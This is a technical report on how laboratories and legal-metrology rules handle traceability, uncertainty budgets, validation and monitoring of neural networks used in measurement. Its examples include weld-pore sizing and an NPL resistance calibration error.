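The tree helps a laboratory show an auditor which document its method follows, but it is a poor guide to which uncertainty is realistic, because the methods in its most firmly established branch leave out the model's error. The border between GUM-6 and the methods beyond it is also debatable. Lanza and colleagues place ensembles outside GUM-6 because ensembles do not use a posterior distribution. Yet in the copper example, JCGM averages four models and treats the choice between them as a source of uncertainty, which is close to what an ensemble does. Lanza and colleagues place dropout sampling inside GUM-6, although they call it a heuristic approximation.

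None of these methods removes the need to sample the inputs. According to Adel and colleagues, many current approaches in machine learning model random errors in the output but not in the inputs. A laboratory with an ensemble can account for both by drawing a set of inputs, picking one of the networks at random, and repeating. When averaging many readings, it should use the same network for every reading within a repeat, so that the readings share the model's error.

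Even this combination can leave out a large part of the error. Predictions from ten networks trained on the power-plant data might agree to within 1 MW and still differ from the true output by 3 or 4 MW, because the output also depends on things the four inputs don't measure. Only a comparison with reference values can show how large that part of the error is, so the budget has to include the scatter of single predictions around those values, whichever method supplies the other components.

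## Whether a learned model can belong to a traceability chain

Comparing a network's predictions with reference values reveals errors that the network's own uncertainty estimate can miss. Metrologists also calibrate instruments by comparing them with reference values, so a laboratory might treat a trained network as one more calibrated instrument between a measurement standard and a result. No experiment can settle whether this is legitimate, and the evidence consists of arguments and of cases where laboratories built or relied on such chains.

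### The case for calibrating a closed box

JCGM's definition of instrument calibration requires a comparison with reference values but does not mention the instrument's mechanism. *The nature of a calibration problem* describes one of the simplest examples, in which someone marks the level of a thermometer's liquid in ice and in boiling water, then divides the distance between the two marks into 100 equal parts. They can do this without knowing why liquids expand.

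The same argument applies to a network. Unlike the parts of a thermometer, a network's weights do not wear or drift, so the same input always gives the same output. Angrisani and colleagues already treat a network this way when they draw a calibration diagram for it. If the known values in the diagram come from traceable measurements, the corrected output has a documented relation to a standard. The inputs also need a traceability chain, and Adel and colleagues expect a laboratory to be able to trace them back to a measuring device.

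On this argument, the chain runs through the reference values used to test the finished network, and not necessarily through the training data. A glassblower can make a good thermometer without measuring any temperature, because the thermometer is calibrated later. Similarly, a network trained on rough labels could give traceable results once a laboratory has calibrated it. Even perfect training labels don't make the results traceable until someone has determined the network's errors.

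Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that the training data and modelling choices become part of the measurement procedure, so two trained systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. This is a good reason to tie each calibration to one set of weights. A retrained network needs a new calibration even if its average test error has not changed, and the laboratory has to record which version produced each result.

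Calibrating a closed box therefore requires reference values with known uncertainties, a statement of the conditions under which the calibration holds, and some assurance that those conditions still hold in use. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) emphasizes much the same points for ordinary instruments, but all three requirements are harder to meet for a network.

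### Reference values with errors of their own

According to Lanza and colleagues, most machine-learning models treat their training data as free of error, which undermines traceability. The harm depends on the kind of error. Suppose a laboratory trains a network to measure groove widths from photographs, using labels from a stylus instrument with a random uncertainty of 3 µm. With many labels, the random errors largely average out during training, but the test labels contain random errors too. If the network and the stylus disagree by 5 µm (root mean square) in the test, the network's own error is only √(5² − 3²) = 4 µm, because the squares of independent errors add. An analyst who ignores the uncertainty of the labels therefore slightly overestimates the network's error.

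An error that all the labels share, by contrast, makes the network look more accurate than it is. If the stylus reads every groove 6 µm too wide, the network learns to do the same, and a test against further stylus readings still gives 5 µm. The true error is √(4² + 6²) = 7.2 µm, and more data from the same stylus will not reveal it. The laboratory needs a few grooves whose width it knows by another method. The uncertainty of those widths then enters the network's uncertainty budget, just as the uncertainty on a standard resistor's certificate enters the budget of a meter.

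Many labels come from people. Lanza and colleagues review a study of injection-moulded parts in which Zhang and colleagues counted differences between annotators as a source of uncertainty, alongside the camera and the lighting. Zhang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from annotators by training the network repeatedly. Repeated training can capture the scatter between annotators but not a habit they all share, such as drawing outlines slightly outside the edge.

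Simulated references have no link to any standard, even though the width of a simulated groove is known exactly. Akpabio and Savari, whose work Lanza and colleagues also review, used synthetic electron-microscope images to train a network that estimates the roughness of lines on computer chips. They added intervals by conformal prediction, which comes with a mathematical guarantee of coverage for images like the synthetic ones. The guarantee extends to a real microscope only as far as the simulation reproduces that microscope's blur and noise. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have the same difficulty with networks trained on simulated collisions.

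A laboratory can supply the missing link by measuring some real samples with a traceable instrument. Lanza and colleagues advise validating a network that replaces a physical measurement or a slow simulation against "trusted reference models or experimental ground truth". These two options are not equivalent for traceability, because a reference model links a network to a standard only if someone has compared the model with measurements.

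### Where the calibration holds

All models have a limited scope, and *Modelling of Networked Measuring Systems* (Sommer, Harris and colleagues, 2023) lists setting the limits of that scope as the first step of modelling. A thermometer's scope can be as simple as 21 to 27 °C. The laboratory tests some points in the range and interpolates between them, which is safe because liquids do not expand in sudden jumps.

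A grid of reference points becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Testing ten levels of each input takes ten points for one input and 10,000 for the power plant's four. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Nearly all of these are speckle that no camera would record, so they don't need testing, but nobody can write down a simple description of the images that do. Interpolating between tested images is also less safe because, as Adel and colleagues note, changes too small for a person to see can alter the class that a network assigns.

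A laboratory can test a random sample instead of a grid. If it draws 300 parts at random from a production line and finds no gross error, it can be 95% confident that the rate of gross errors is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one gross error in 300 parts with 95% probability. This calculation does not depend on the number of pixels, but the result applies only to that production line as it was during the test. Sommer and colleagues point out that learning theory usually guarantees stable behaviour only if the training and test data come from the same distribution, and that models with many parameters are affected most when the distributions differ.

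The distribution of parts can shift even when each part resembles those in the training data. Suppose a factory makes rods with an average length of 100 mm and a standard deviation of 0.10 mm, and measures them with a sensor that has a random error of 0.05 mm. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to move each reading one fifth of the way towards 100 mm, because 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.8. This is the best correction for this mix of rods. If the factory then switches to rods that average 100.20 mm, the network reports 100.16 mm on average, although the sensor and the network have not changed and the training data contained many rods 100.20 mm long. A conventional calibration, which fits the sensor's readings to known lengths and then inverts the curve, would not have this bias, because it does not depend on how common each length is.

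Some programs check whether a new input resembles the training data. In another case from Lanza and colleagues, Staar and colleagues trained a network to map images of defect-free surfaces to neighbouring points, and treated a large distance from those points as a sign of an anomaly. Such a check can flag an unfamiliar surface, but it would pass each of the rods.

It is safer to keep measuring references during use. The National Physical Laboratory's self-validating thermocouple does this with its built-in melting point. For factories, *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) recommends periodic comparisons between a model's estimates and traceable measurements, plus an extra measurement whenever the model's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The periodic comparisons are more valuable because they would expose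 the error in the rods even if the model's estimated uncertainty stayed low. They are not always easy to arrange, however, and the roadmap acknowledges that traceability is difficult for built-in sensors that are hard to remove for calibration.

### From a coordinate machine to a weld pore

Maculotti, Giorio and colleagues (2025), in *Traceability and uncertainty of defects automated measurements by CNN-powered Machine Vision Systems*, attempted a complete traceability chain at the Politecnico di Torino for measuring pores on the surface of welds between aluminium car parts. The strictest quality level allows pores up to 0.4 mm across, so they required an expanded uncertainty (coverage factor 2) of at most a third of that, 133 µm.

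The chain has four steps:

1. A coordinate measuring machine, which determines the positions of points on an object very precisely, measures a turned aluminium step.
2. A camera system photographs the same step from many angles and computes its dimensions by photogrammetry. The differences from the machine's values give the errors of the camera system.
3. In photographs of a weld, one network finds the part and another marks the pixels that belong to pores.
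4. A program uses the photogrammetry to convert the marked pixels into points in space, from which it can calculate the size of each pore.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Coordinate machine and reference step | 4.8 µm |
| Average error of the camera system (82.7 µm, divided by √3) | 48 µm |
| Scatter of that error | 15 µm |
| Fitting of surfaces to the points | 8.3 µm |
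| Marking of pores by the network | 42.1 µm |
| Combined | 66.1 µm |

Doubling the last figure gives 132.2 µm, which meets the requirement by less than 1 µm.

The study also shows that the usual machine-learning scores are a poor guide to measurement uncertainty. One common score is the area shared by the network's outline and an expert's outline, divided by the total area the two cover. The same type of network scored higher with a lower-resolution camera than with the original one (0.694 compared with 0.665), but it contributed almost twice as much to the uncertainty (80.5 µm compared with 42.1 µm).

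The camera's part of the chain leads back to a standard, but this part has two flaws. The team knew that the camera system had an average error of 82.7 µm. Under JCGM's rule in GUM-6, such an error should be corrected instead of widening the uncertainty. Correcting it would reduce the expanded uncertainty to about 90 µm. However, the correction might not apply to pores, because the smallest step on the reference object was 1.447 mm, more than three times the largest permitted pore. The step is also a smooth machined surface, unlike a weld.

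The network's link is weaker because its reference values are outlines that experts drew by hand, and the budget contains no uncertainty for them. If the outlines added a standard uncertainty of more than about 7 µm, the total would exceed 133 µm.

The formula for the network's error can also understate an error in diameter. It uses the distance from each marked point to the nearest point inside the expert's outline, and the reverse, so all points on which the two agree count as zero. If a pore were 400 µm across and the network marked a circle 480 µm across with the same centre, the overlap score would be 0.69, close to the scores in the study. The average distance would be less than 4 µm, and the formula would give a standard uncertainty of about 7 µm, although the diameter would be wrong by 80 µm. The team's 42.1 µm is therefore not the uncertainty of a pore's diameter. Part of it may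 come from marked spots that lie far from any real pore.

The range of conditions was narrow too. The team made six welded parts, took 451 photographs of them, and divided the photographs into training, validation and test sets. If the division was random, most of the test photographs show welds that also appear in the training set from another angle.

Maculotti and colleagues plan to test the method on parts with calibrated defects, which would be a big improvement. A set of small pits with certified diameters between, say, 0.2 and 0.6 mm would test the camera and the network together on the quantity the inspector wants, and the hand-drawn outlines would be needed only for training.

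### A resistance error that lasted 14 years

Conventional traceability chains also fail, even at national laboratories. *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (Giblin, Fletcher and Porter, 2025) describes a fault in the National Physical Laboratory's calibration of 100 MΩ and 1 GΩ resistors. Between 2001 and 2015, the results were wrong by about 0.7 parts per million (ppm). The stated uncertainty, with a coverage factor of 2, was 1.6 ppm for the 1 GΩ resistors and 0.4 ppm, less than the error, for the 100 MΩ resistors.

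The laboratory compared the current through each customer's resistor with the current through a known 10 MΩ resistor. Leads and relay contacts added between 5 and 10 Ω to the known resistor. A voltmeter in the circuit recorded the data needed to correct for this, but the analysis software used its readings incorrectly. The calculated values for customers' resistors were therefore too low by 0.5 to 1 ppm, the ratio of the extra resistance to 10 MΩ.

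In 2006, the laboratory took part in an international comparison with 21 participants, which should have been able to catch such errors but was not precise enough to detect one of 0.7 ppm. The 1 GΩ resistor that travelled between the laboratories gave unusually scattered readings, and the National Physical Laboratory reported an uncertainty of 4 ppm for it. The best of the other participants reported 3.8 ppm and most reported about 10 ppm.

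Research revealed the error. In early 2015, Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, sent a new type of current amplifier to Britain to test whether it stayed stable during transport. The British results for both of its channels were about 1.5 ppm below the German ones. Either both channels had shifted by the same amount on the way to Britain and shifted back on the way home, or the British reference was wrong. The British staff checked their own equipment and found the fault within days.

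They could have found it sooner. Measurements had occasionally been wrong by more than 10 ppm, and the operators had reset the equipment and started again. Dirt on the relay contacts had caused these errors by greatly increasing the same extra resistance.

The laboratory had kept all its raw data, including the voltmeter readings, so it could recalculate the 93 affected calibrations and write to the 17 customers. None of them considered the error a problem, since most needed much less accuracy. Giblin and colleagues recommend that a laboratory keep its uncertainty at least ten times smaller than its customers need.

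A laboratory that uses a network can copy most of this. It can keep the original images as well as the network's outputs, investigate strange results before discarding them, and compare the network with a different method. The comparison must be independent and precise enough to detect the errors of interest. A reference with an uncertainty of 100 µm cannot reveal an error of 20 µm. Two networks trained on the same labels may agree closely because they share the same mistake, just as two resistors calibrated on the faulty equipment would have seemed consistent.

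### Reliability without understanding

Philosophers have long debated whether to trust a computation that nobody can follow. In 2009, Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. He considered most computational science opaque because "no human can examine and justify every element" of the computations.

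Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish between being unable to access every step of a computation and being unable to check all the steps in the time available. They reject the requirement that justification needs both access and checking, under which scientists could not justifiably believe most simulation results. Under their "computational reliabilism", scientists can justifiably believe a result if the process that produced it is reliable, and the evidence for reliability can come from outside the computation. They list four sources of this evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

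The resistance error largely supports them. The faulty calculation was short and rested on simple circuit theory, so a competent person could have checked every step, but nobody found the mistake that way in 14 years, and it was an outside comparison that exposed it. Because the staff understood the calculation, they could then locate the fault and use the correct equation to recalculate the value for each of the 93 calibrations. If a network had produced the results, they could have retrained it and run it again on the stored data, but they would have had less reason to believe that the fault was gone.

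Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations, and not all of their four sources apply to networks. Verification usually means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that simulations use known equations and numerical methods that mathematicians have justified. A trained network does its arithmetic correctly, but nobody can state the principles that the arithmetic implements, so there is nothing to verify it against.

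Duede also denies that we can trust networks for the same reasons as physical instruments. Astronomers used telescopes before anyone could properly explain refraction, and alchemists used litmus without any theory of acidity. He considers their trust justified because a physical process linked the world to the instrument's behaviour and worked consistently within tested limits. A network's output depends on a learned function with unknown limits, and networks with equal test scores can behave very differently in use. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but he thinks the justification must differ in kind from the ones we have for instruments and for human experts.

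This contrast seems too sharp. Light from the pore reaches the camera by an ordinary physical process, and the network always handles the same image in the same way. But the user does not know which changes affect the result. Someone who puts a thermometer in a bath knows that the colour of the water is irrelevant, because nothing in the thermometer responds to colour, whereas a user measuring pores from photographs cannot be sure that the colour of the lamp is irrelevant without testing it.

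Tal's *Calibration* (2017) treats calibration as modelling the measurement process, which is more than filling in a table of comparisons. The laboratory needs some idea of what affects the indications to know which conditions to record, vary or hold fixed, so it can never treat the instrument as a completely closed box. Engineers have the necessary understanding, which is mostly about lamps, lenses and metal surfaces. The laboratory does not need to understand the network's weights, which nobody does.

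Within a tested domain, a reliable model is therefore enough even if no one understands its weights, provided that someone understands the measurement well enough to say where the domain ends. Humphreys later raised an objection that applies even there. An error may be too rare to change a system's success rate but so serious that people should stop relying on it. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when one of the indicators of reliability was missing, inadequate or incorrect. He wants to specify in advance when users should suspend or revise their trust.

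Durán's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Software reused from Ariane 4 stored horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, but Ariane 5's velocity was too large for that format. The rocket left its course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. The software had worked on Ariane 4 and in all the testing for Ariane 5, but nobody had adequately checked that it suited the new rocket's different trajectory. A metrologist would describe this as using an instrument outside its calibrated range.

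However, not every rare error can be explained this way. The 300 parts without a gross error are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 1%, even if production never changes. That rate may be tolerable when the result is an average over many pores, but not when a single missed pore could crack a safety-critical weld. For such a weld, the laboratory needs many more tests or a second inspection that does not depend on the network.

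A network's good record within the tested domain provides little support for its results outside it. A physicist may extend a thermometer's formula by a few degrees because the expansion of the liquid is known at those temperatures too. No comparable argument exists for an ordinary network, so a laboratory should not call an extrapolated result traceable until it has made new comparisons.

### What Grad-CAM and SHAP add

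Several tools estimate which parts of an input influenced a network's output, in order to make the network less opaque. Adel and colleagues argue that such explainable AI supports traceability. Traceability gives users a consistent understanding of measurements by linking them to a common reference, and explanations are meant to do something similar for predictions. This is only an analogy, because an explanation contains neither a reference value nor an uncertainty and so cannot serve as a link in a chain of calibrations.

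Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a heat map whose bright areas are the parts of an image that raised a convolutional network's score for a class such as "pore". The network's later layers contain maps of where certain patterns occur in the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score would change if each map changed slightly, then adds the maps together, weighted by these sensitivities.

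Grad-CAM maps are coarse. The pore network of Maculotti and colleagues uses a standard encoder, ResNet-18, which shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction by its last layer. A Grad-CAM map from that layer would have one value for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. It might show that the network was responding to glare next to a pore, but not that it had drawn the pore's edge two pixels too far out.

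SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a prediction among the inputs. It starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. We can try this on the formula R = V/I, with a baseline of 5 V and 20 mA (250 Ω) and actual readings of 6 V and 25 mA (240 Ω):

| Order | Effect of the voltage | Effect of the current |
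|---|---|---|
| Voltage first | +50 Ω | −60 Ω |
| Current first | +40 Ω | −50 Ω |
| Average (SHAP value) | +45 Ω | −55 Ω |

The two averages add up to −10 Ω, exactly the difference between the prediction and the baseline. The sum would match that difference just as exactly if the ammeter were faulty or the formula wrong, because SHAP describes how the model arrived at its output and does not compare that output with the true resistance. Žliobaitė makes the more general point that an explanation of an output may do little to clarify whether the measurement is valid.

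Duede adds that the common methods explain how a network responds to particular inputs but do not reveal general rules that would predict where it fails. Duede also reports that researchers have found some of these methods fragile, and unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model.

The tools are still useful for finding influences that nobody thought of. Durán recounts a well-known case in which a program meant to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on the snow in the background. It could have scored excellently on similar photographs, but a heat map centred on the snow would have given users reason not to trust it in summer. Similarly, if a map for a weld keeps highlighting reflections, the engineer should photograph a calibrated pit with the lamp in several positions. If the measured diameter changes by 15 µm, the laboratory has to fix the lamp in place or include its position in the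 uncertainty budget.

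## What software validation rules require of a learned component

If a supplier replaces a network's weights, the laboratory's calibration diagram no longer describes the network in use. Rules for measurement software aim to prevent this and to ensure that the software was correct to begin with. For a network, these rules can establish which version is running, but they give much less evidence that its results are accurate.

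### Reference data with known answers

Validating a conventional program starts with a specification, such as "fit a straight line by least squares". A reviewer compares the code with it, then someone runs the program on data with a known answer.

Running the program can reveal errors that a reviewer would miss. For example, the standard deviation of 100,000,001, 100,000,002 and 100,000,003 is exactly 1. A common shortcut for the variance is to add up the squares, subtract n times the square of the mean, and divide by n − 1. The algebra is correct, so a reviewer would probably approve it. But the squares have 17 digits, and double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16, so a program that uses the shortcut loses the last digits and returns 0.

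NIST publishes 58 data sets with certified answers for testing statistical software on simple statistics, analysis of variance, and linear and nonlinear regression. One of the hardest is the Longley data set, which has 16 observations and six explanatory variables. Several of these variables rise almost in step, which greatly magnifies rounding errors. The certified value of the first slope is 15.0618722713733, which the software company Stata reproduces in its own tests. NIST's *Linear Regression* explains that programs often fail such tests even though reliable code exists, because their developers did not choose the best algorithm or implement it well.

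The certified standard deviation of that slope is 84.9, more than five times the slope itself, so the data hardly determine it. NIST certifies the calculation but does not claim that the regression is a good model. That is enough for a regression program, because the user chooses the model and takes responsibility for it. With a neural network, the arithmetic is rarely in doubt, but the user needs to know whether the learned model gives the right value of the measurand.

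European metrology institutes offer a similar online service, called TraCIM. EURAMET's *Traceability for computationally-intensive metrology* describes the project that developed it and explains the need for it, since small coding errors can cause problems that are very hard to spot. EURAMET's *Validation of software development and analysis tools using TraCIM* calls a data set and its correct result a "reference pair". According to *TraCIM*, a page about the service from the German institute PTB, the tests are fully automated, and both people and machines can use the service.

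### Clause 7.11 of ISO/IEC 17025

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation bodies use it to decide whether a laboratory is competent. Clause 7.11 deals with data and software. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap Analysis*, a guide from the Australian accreditation body, summarises what the laboratory must do:

- have access to the data and information it needs for its work;
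- validate any system that collects, processes, reports or stores data before introducing it, including the interfaces within the system;
- authorise, document and validate every change before it takes effect, including changes to purchased software;
- protect the system against unauthorised access, tampering and loss, and record its failures;
- ensure that an outside provider running the system meets the same requirements;
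- keep instructions and reference data readily available to staff;
- check calculations and data transfers.

A network that turns images into diameters processes data, so these requirements apply to it. New weights are a change to the system even if the program that loads them stays the same. The laboratory must validate that change before using it, so a laboratory that sends its images to a supplier's online model needs a contract that fixes the version. Otherwise the supplier could update the model without notice.

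When work turns out to be wrong, the standard also requires the laboratory to assess the effect on earlier results, notify customers and recall work if necessary. The National Physical Laboratory could do this for its 93 faulty resistance calibrations because it had kept the raw data.

Clause 7.11 does not specify how many tests a validation needs or what failure rate is acceptable. This omission hardly matters for a spreadsheet, which a few hand calculations can validate, but validating a network depends almost entirely on the tests.

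### A network's code and its behaviour

The requirement "Measure the diameter of the pore" states a network's purpose but not how to calculate the diameter from the pixels. The developer instead supplies examples, which specify the right answer only for the images they contain.

Reading the code does not help much either. Esche, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules*, trained two networks with the same structure and 1,153,114 weights each. One sorted vehicles into cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles, as a police speed camera might do to apply the right speed limit. The other had also learned to recognise horses and birds. A reviewer who read only the code would see no difference.

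Reference data are still useful for testing a network, but each test is weaker evidence of how the network will perform on other data. Numerical analysts know what makes a regression difficult, so a program that gets the Longley data right will almost certainly handle easier data too. Nobody has a comparable scale of difficulty for photographs of welds, and a network may measure a faint, blurred pore correctly but miss a clear one.

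In *Software validation services*, the Dutch metrology institute VSL offers to test conventional software on reference data sets based on a standard or on the customer's stated aim. For machine learning, it instead designs a procedure for each customer. This can include tests of the finished model, an assessment of whether the training data are relevant, and adversarial tests, which search for inputs that make the model fail. Adversarial tests can find failures that a random sample would probably miss, but they don't show how often such failures occur in normal use.

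### What 3,000 passed tests show

The previous section used 300 parts to limit the rate of gross errors to 1%. The same calculation works for any number of tests. If a network fails on a proportion p of parts, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests.

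The laboratory has to define a failure in advance, for example as an error of more than 50 µm in the diameter. The tests must also be independent, and the parts must be a random sample of those the network will measure. The limit rises quickly when these conditions do not hold, or when we ask about only some of the parts:

| Test | Number that counts | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
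| 3,000 random parts, no failures | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 random parts, one failure | 3,000 | 0.16% |
| 50 photographs of each of 60 parts, no failures | 60, if all photographs of a part pass or fail together | 4.9% |
| Shiny parts only, if they make up 1% of 3,000 parts, no failures | 30 | 9.5% |

The last row matters to a customer who buys only shiny parts. The test results are consistent with a network that fails on fewer than 0.1% of all parts but on one in eleven shiny parts.

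Choosing among several versions of a network also weakens the result. A network with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a developer trains 20 such networks whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer should use other data to choose a version and run the 3,000 tests only once. Overlap between training and test data, a common error in published studies, makes the limit meaningless.

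The limit also applies only to the population that was sampled. If the supplier introduces a new surface finish on 5% of parts and the network fails on half of those, the failure rate rises to at least 2.5%, 25 times the limit. The old test results would not show this increase.

### OIML's rules for software that learns

Legal metrology covers instruments that the law regulates, such as petrol pumps, electricity meters and shop scales. Its rules for learned components are more specific than those for laboratories. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) drafts model regulations for its member states. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (D 31, 2023) guides the committees that write these regulations.

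An authority normally examines one or more specimens of a new design and issues a certificate for the type. OIML therefore distinguishes between type-specific and device-specific parameters. The type evaluation fixes the type-specific parameters, which are the same in every instrument of the type. Device-specific parameters differ between instruments. For example, the span adjustment of a scale corrects for small differences in the sensor.

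The 2023 edition adds the "dynamic module", software whose behaviour depends on predefined device-specific parameters that may change during use. A network that keeps learning inside a meter fits this definition, with its weights as the parameters. A "snapshot" is a record of the module at one moment and can include the network's structure, its weights and the history of their changes.

OIML gives an example of how to track such a network. A version number identifies its structure, and a hash identifies its weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. The instrument logs a new hash whenever the weights change. It also keeps each set of weights available on request for the period that national law requires, using external storage if its own space is limited. OIML lists this solution as acceptable for instruments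 with a normal risk level, but not a raised one.

The manufacturer must describe the structure, the training process and the training data, and must explain how an inspector can check an instrument whose weights have changed. Results that depend on a dynamic module must carry a mark or statement saying so. OIML also acknowledges that tests and code inspection can cover the instrument only as it is at one moment. It warns the committees that the usual assumption that an instrument behaves predictably between the points tested may not hold with a dynamic module.

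Two parts of these rules seem poorly suited to networks. First, the definition of a dynamic module excludes a network whose weights are the same in every instrument and never change in use. The special requirements to describe the training data and mark the results therefore do not apply to such a network, even though, as with a dynamic module, nobody can read its behaviour from the code. Most of the networks discussed so far in this report are fixed in this way.

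The other problem concerns updates. If a manufacturer sends new device-specific parameters to a meter, OIML recommends verifying the meter again before its next legal use. If the meter learns new weights by itself, a log entry may be enough, depending on national law, even though weights learned alone in the field are no safer than weights the manufacturer tested first.

### When retraining needs a new certificate

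*The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology* (Thiel, 2025) applies OIML's distinction to retraining. Thiel, who works at PTB, wrote it to explain what the EU's AI Act means for measuring instruments, most of which fall outside the Act's high-risk class.

| Change | Consequence, according to Thiel |
|---|---|
| Learning adjusts device-specific weights in a way that the manufacturer planned and the authority assessed | No new certificate, if the instrument records the change |
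| Learning changes type-specific parameters | May count as a substantial modification and need a new certificate |
| The manufacturer changes the structure, for example by adding a layer | May count as a substantial modification and need a new certificate |

Thiel compares the first case to the daily recalibration of an instrument, which changes parameters without requiring a new certificate. The comparison is reasonable for a network with a few weights that learning can change only slightly, but less convincing for one with a million weights. A span adjustment multiplies every reading by the same factor, so an inspector can check it with one or two reference masses. But retraining a network can improve its results for one kind of object and make them worse for another.

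A network's structure is also a poor guide to how much has changed. Esche and colleagues' network for vehicles and their network for horses and birds differ only in their weights. Conversely, adding a layer that passes its input on unchanged leaves the results exactly the same. Thiel's more useful condition is that the change must not alter the intended function or performance in a way the original assessment did not anticipate.

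A manufacturer cannot plan the new weights in advance, but it can plan limits on how the instrument performs with them. For example, the instrument could run each new set of weights on 500 stored images with known values and return to the old weights if the errors exceed a limit. If the instrument retrains often, it may eventually accept weights that work well on those 500 images but on few others. OIML mentions that national authorities may want to develop their own data sets to test instruments in the field, particularly those with dynamic modules. If an authority keeps its data secret, manufacturers cannot train on them.

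EU law forbids manufacturers to use machine learning to exploit the permitted error. If the limit were 0.5%, a meter that learned to read 0.4% high on every sale would pass each individual test but would cost customers €4,000 on every million euros of sales. Thiel expects the assessment before meters go on sale to detect such methods. But a meter that continues to learn could develop the bias afterwards, so inspectors should also check whether the errors of meters in use average close to zero.

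### What the WELMEC guides examine

In Europe, manufacturers and examiners usually follow the guides of WELMEC, a cooperation between national legal metrology authorities. The core requirement of WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026), known as Guide 7.2, is that the instrument must protect the integrity, authenticity and availability of all its "assets". These are the software, parameters, measurement data, results, evidence of any intervention, and inscriptions.

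The examiner lists the assets and checks how the manufacturer protects each one against the attacks in a catalogue, such as replacing a component or loading false software. The manufacturer can use a solution that WELMEC already accepts or justify its own with a risk assessment. Examiners see the source code only for instruments in the higher risk classes. If someone can change a parameter without a new verification of the instrument, the log must at least show which parameter changed and when.

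The core requirement has little to do with accuracy. A network that reads every pore 20% too small can still meet it if nobody can alter its weights unnoticed. WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026), the companion Guide 7.1, states that the software guides cover protection, not functional requirements. WELMEC leaves most functional requirements to the working groups for each kind of instrument. The instrument must still keep within its legal error limits in separate tests.

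Protection matters indirectly, because an accuracy test is useful only if the tested network is the one in use. A seal and a hash can show that it is, but they cannot make up for a test that included too few kinds of input.

Thiel expected OIML's new rules on dynamic modules to reach the WELMEC guides soon, and some of them now appear in an informative annex of Guide 7.1. Under the annex, manufacturers should disclose that an instrument contains a dynamic module and mark each result that depends on it. Customers who see that a result depends on a learning module still don't know how large the error may be.

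### What accreditation bodies expect

In March 2026, the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, explained in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* how their existing rules apply to AI, without setting new requirements. They reminded accredited organisations, including testing and calibration laboratories and certification bodies, that they must report significant changes in their equipment or methods as early as possible, and that introducing AI is such a change.

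The notification should describe the system's purpose, training data and method, where the organisation uses it, and how far the organisation relies on it. UKAS and DAkkS distinguish three degrees of reliance: administrative support, advice, and attempts to delegate decisions. The more the organisation relies on the output, the more thorough the validation has to be. Using AI to translate an internal email requires little more than confidentiality, but translating technical documents that assessors will use as evidence requires more validation, even if the software is the same. A system that continues to learn may need continuous validation.

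The strictest rule forbids an organisation from delegating the final decision on conformity to AI. A network can outline a pore and a program can calculate its diameter, but a competent person must be responsible for certifying the product.

An inspector's signature alone adds little protection, because an inspector who sees the network's outline before looking at the weld may accept it too readily. This tendency is called automation bias, and UKAS and DAkkS ask organisations to guard against it. One way is to have the inspector measure a random sample of the parts without seeing the network's results. Comparing the inspector's measurements with the network's also gives an estimate of how often the two disagree.

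According to NATA, ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories that report whether an item meets a specification to document their decision rule and consider the risk of wrong decisions. A rule might accept a weld only if the measured diameter plus its expanded uncertainty is below 0.4 mm. A network that outputs only "pass" or "fail" provides no diameter or uncertainty for such a rule. The laboratory would have to base its rule on the measured rates of false passes and false failures instead.

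### Monitoring after release

The camera, the lamp and the parts can change even if the weights never do. Laboratories commonly monitor an instrument with a check standard, a stable object that they measure at regular intervals. They plot the results on a control chart, usually with limits three standard deviations on either side of the long-term mean.

Suppose the check standard is a pit whose measured diameter averages 402 µm with a standard deviation of 5 µm. The limits are then 387 and 417 µm. If the lamp fades and the results shift by 5 µm, each measurement has only a 2.3% chance of falling outside the limits, so detection takes 44 measurements on average, though large shifts are detected much sooner. Plotting the means of four independent measurements halves the standard deviation and reduces the average for the 5 µm shift to about 25 measurements.

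A check standard tests the camera, lamp and network together, but only on one object. In the rod example in the previous section, a network became biased because the factory changed the average length of its rods. A check rod would have given the same reading before and after the change. To detect this kind of error, the laboratory has to take parts at random from current production and measure them with a traceable instrument. At ten parts a day, repeating the test with 3,000 parts would take 300 days. But if the failure rate suddenly rose to 2%, the first failure would appear after about five days on average.

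A third check covers only the software. The laboratory stores some raw images and runs them again after every update. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, something in the software has changed, even if the hash of the weights is the same. The cause may be a new version of the program that resizes the images.

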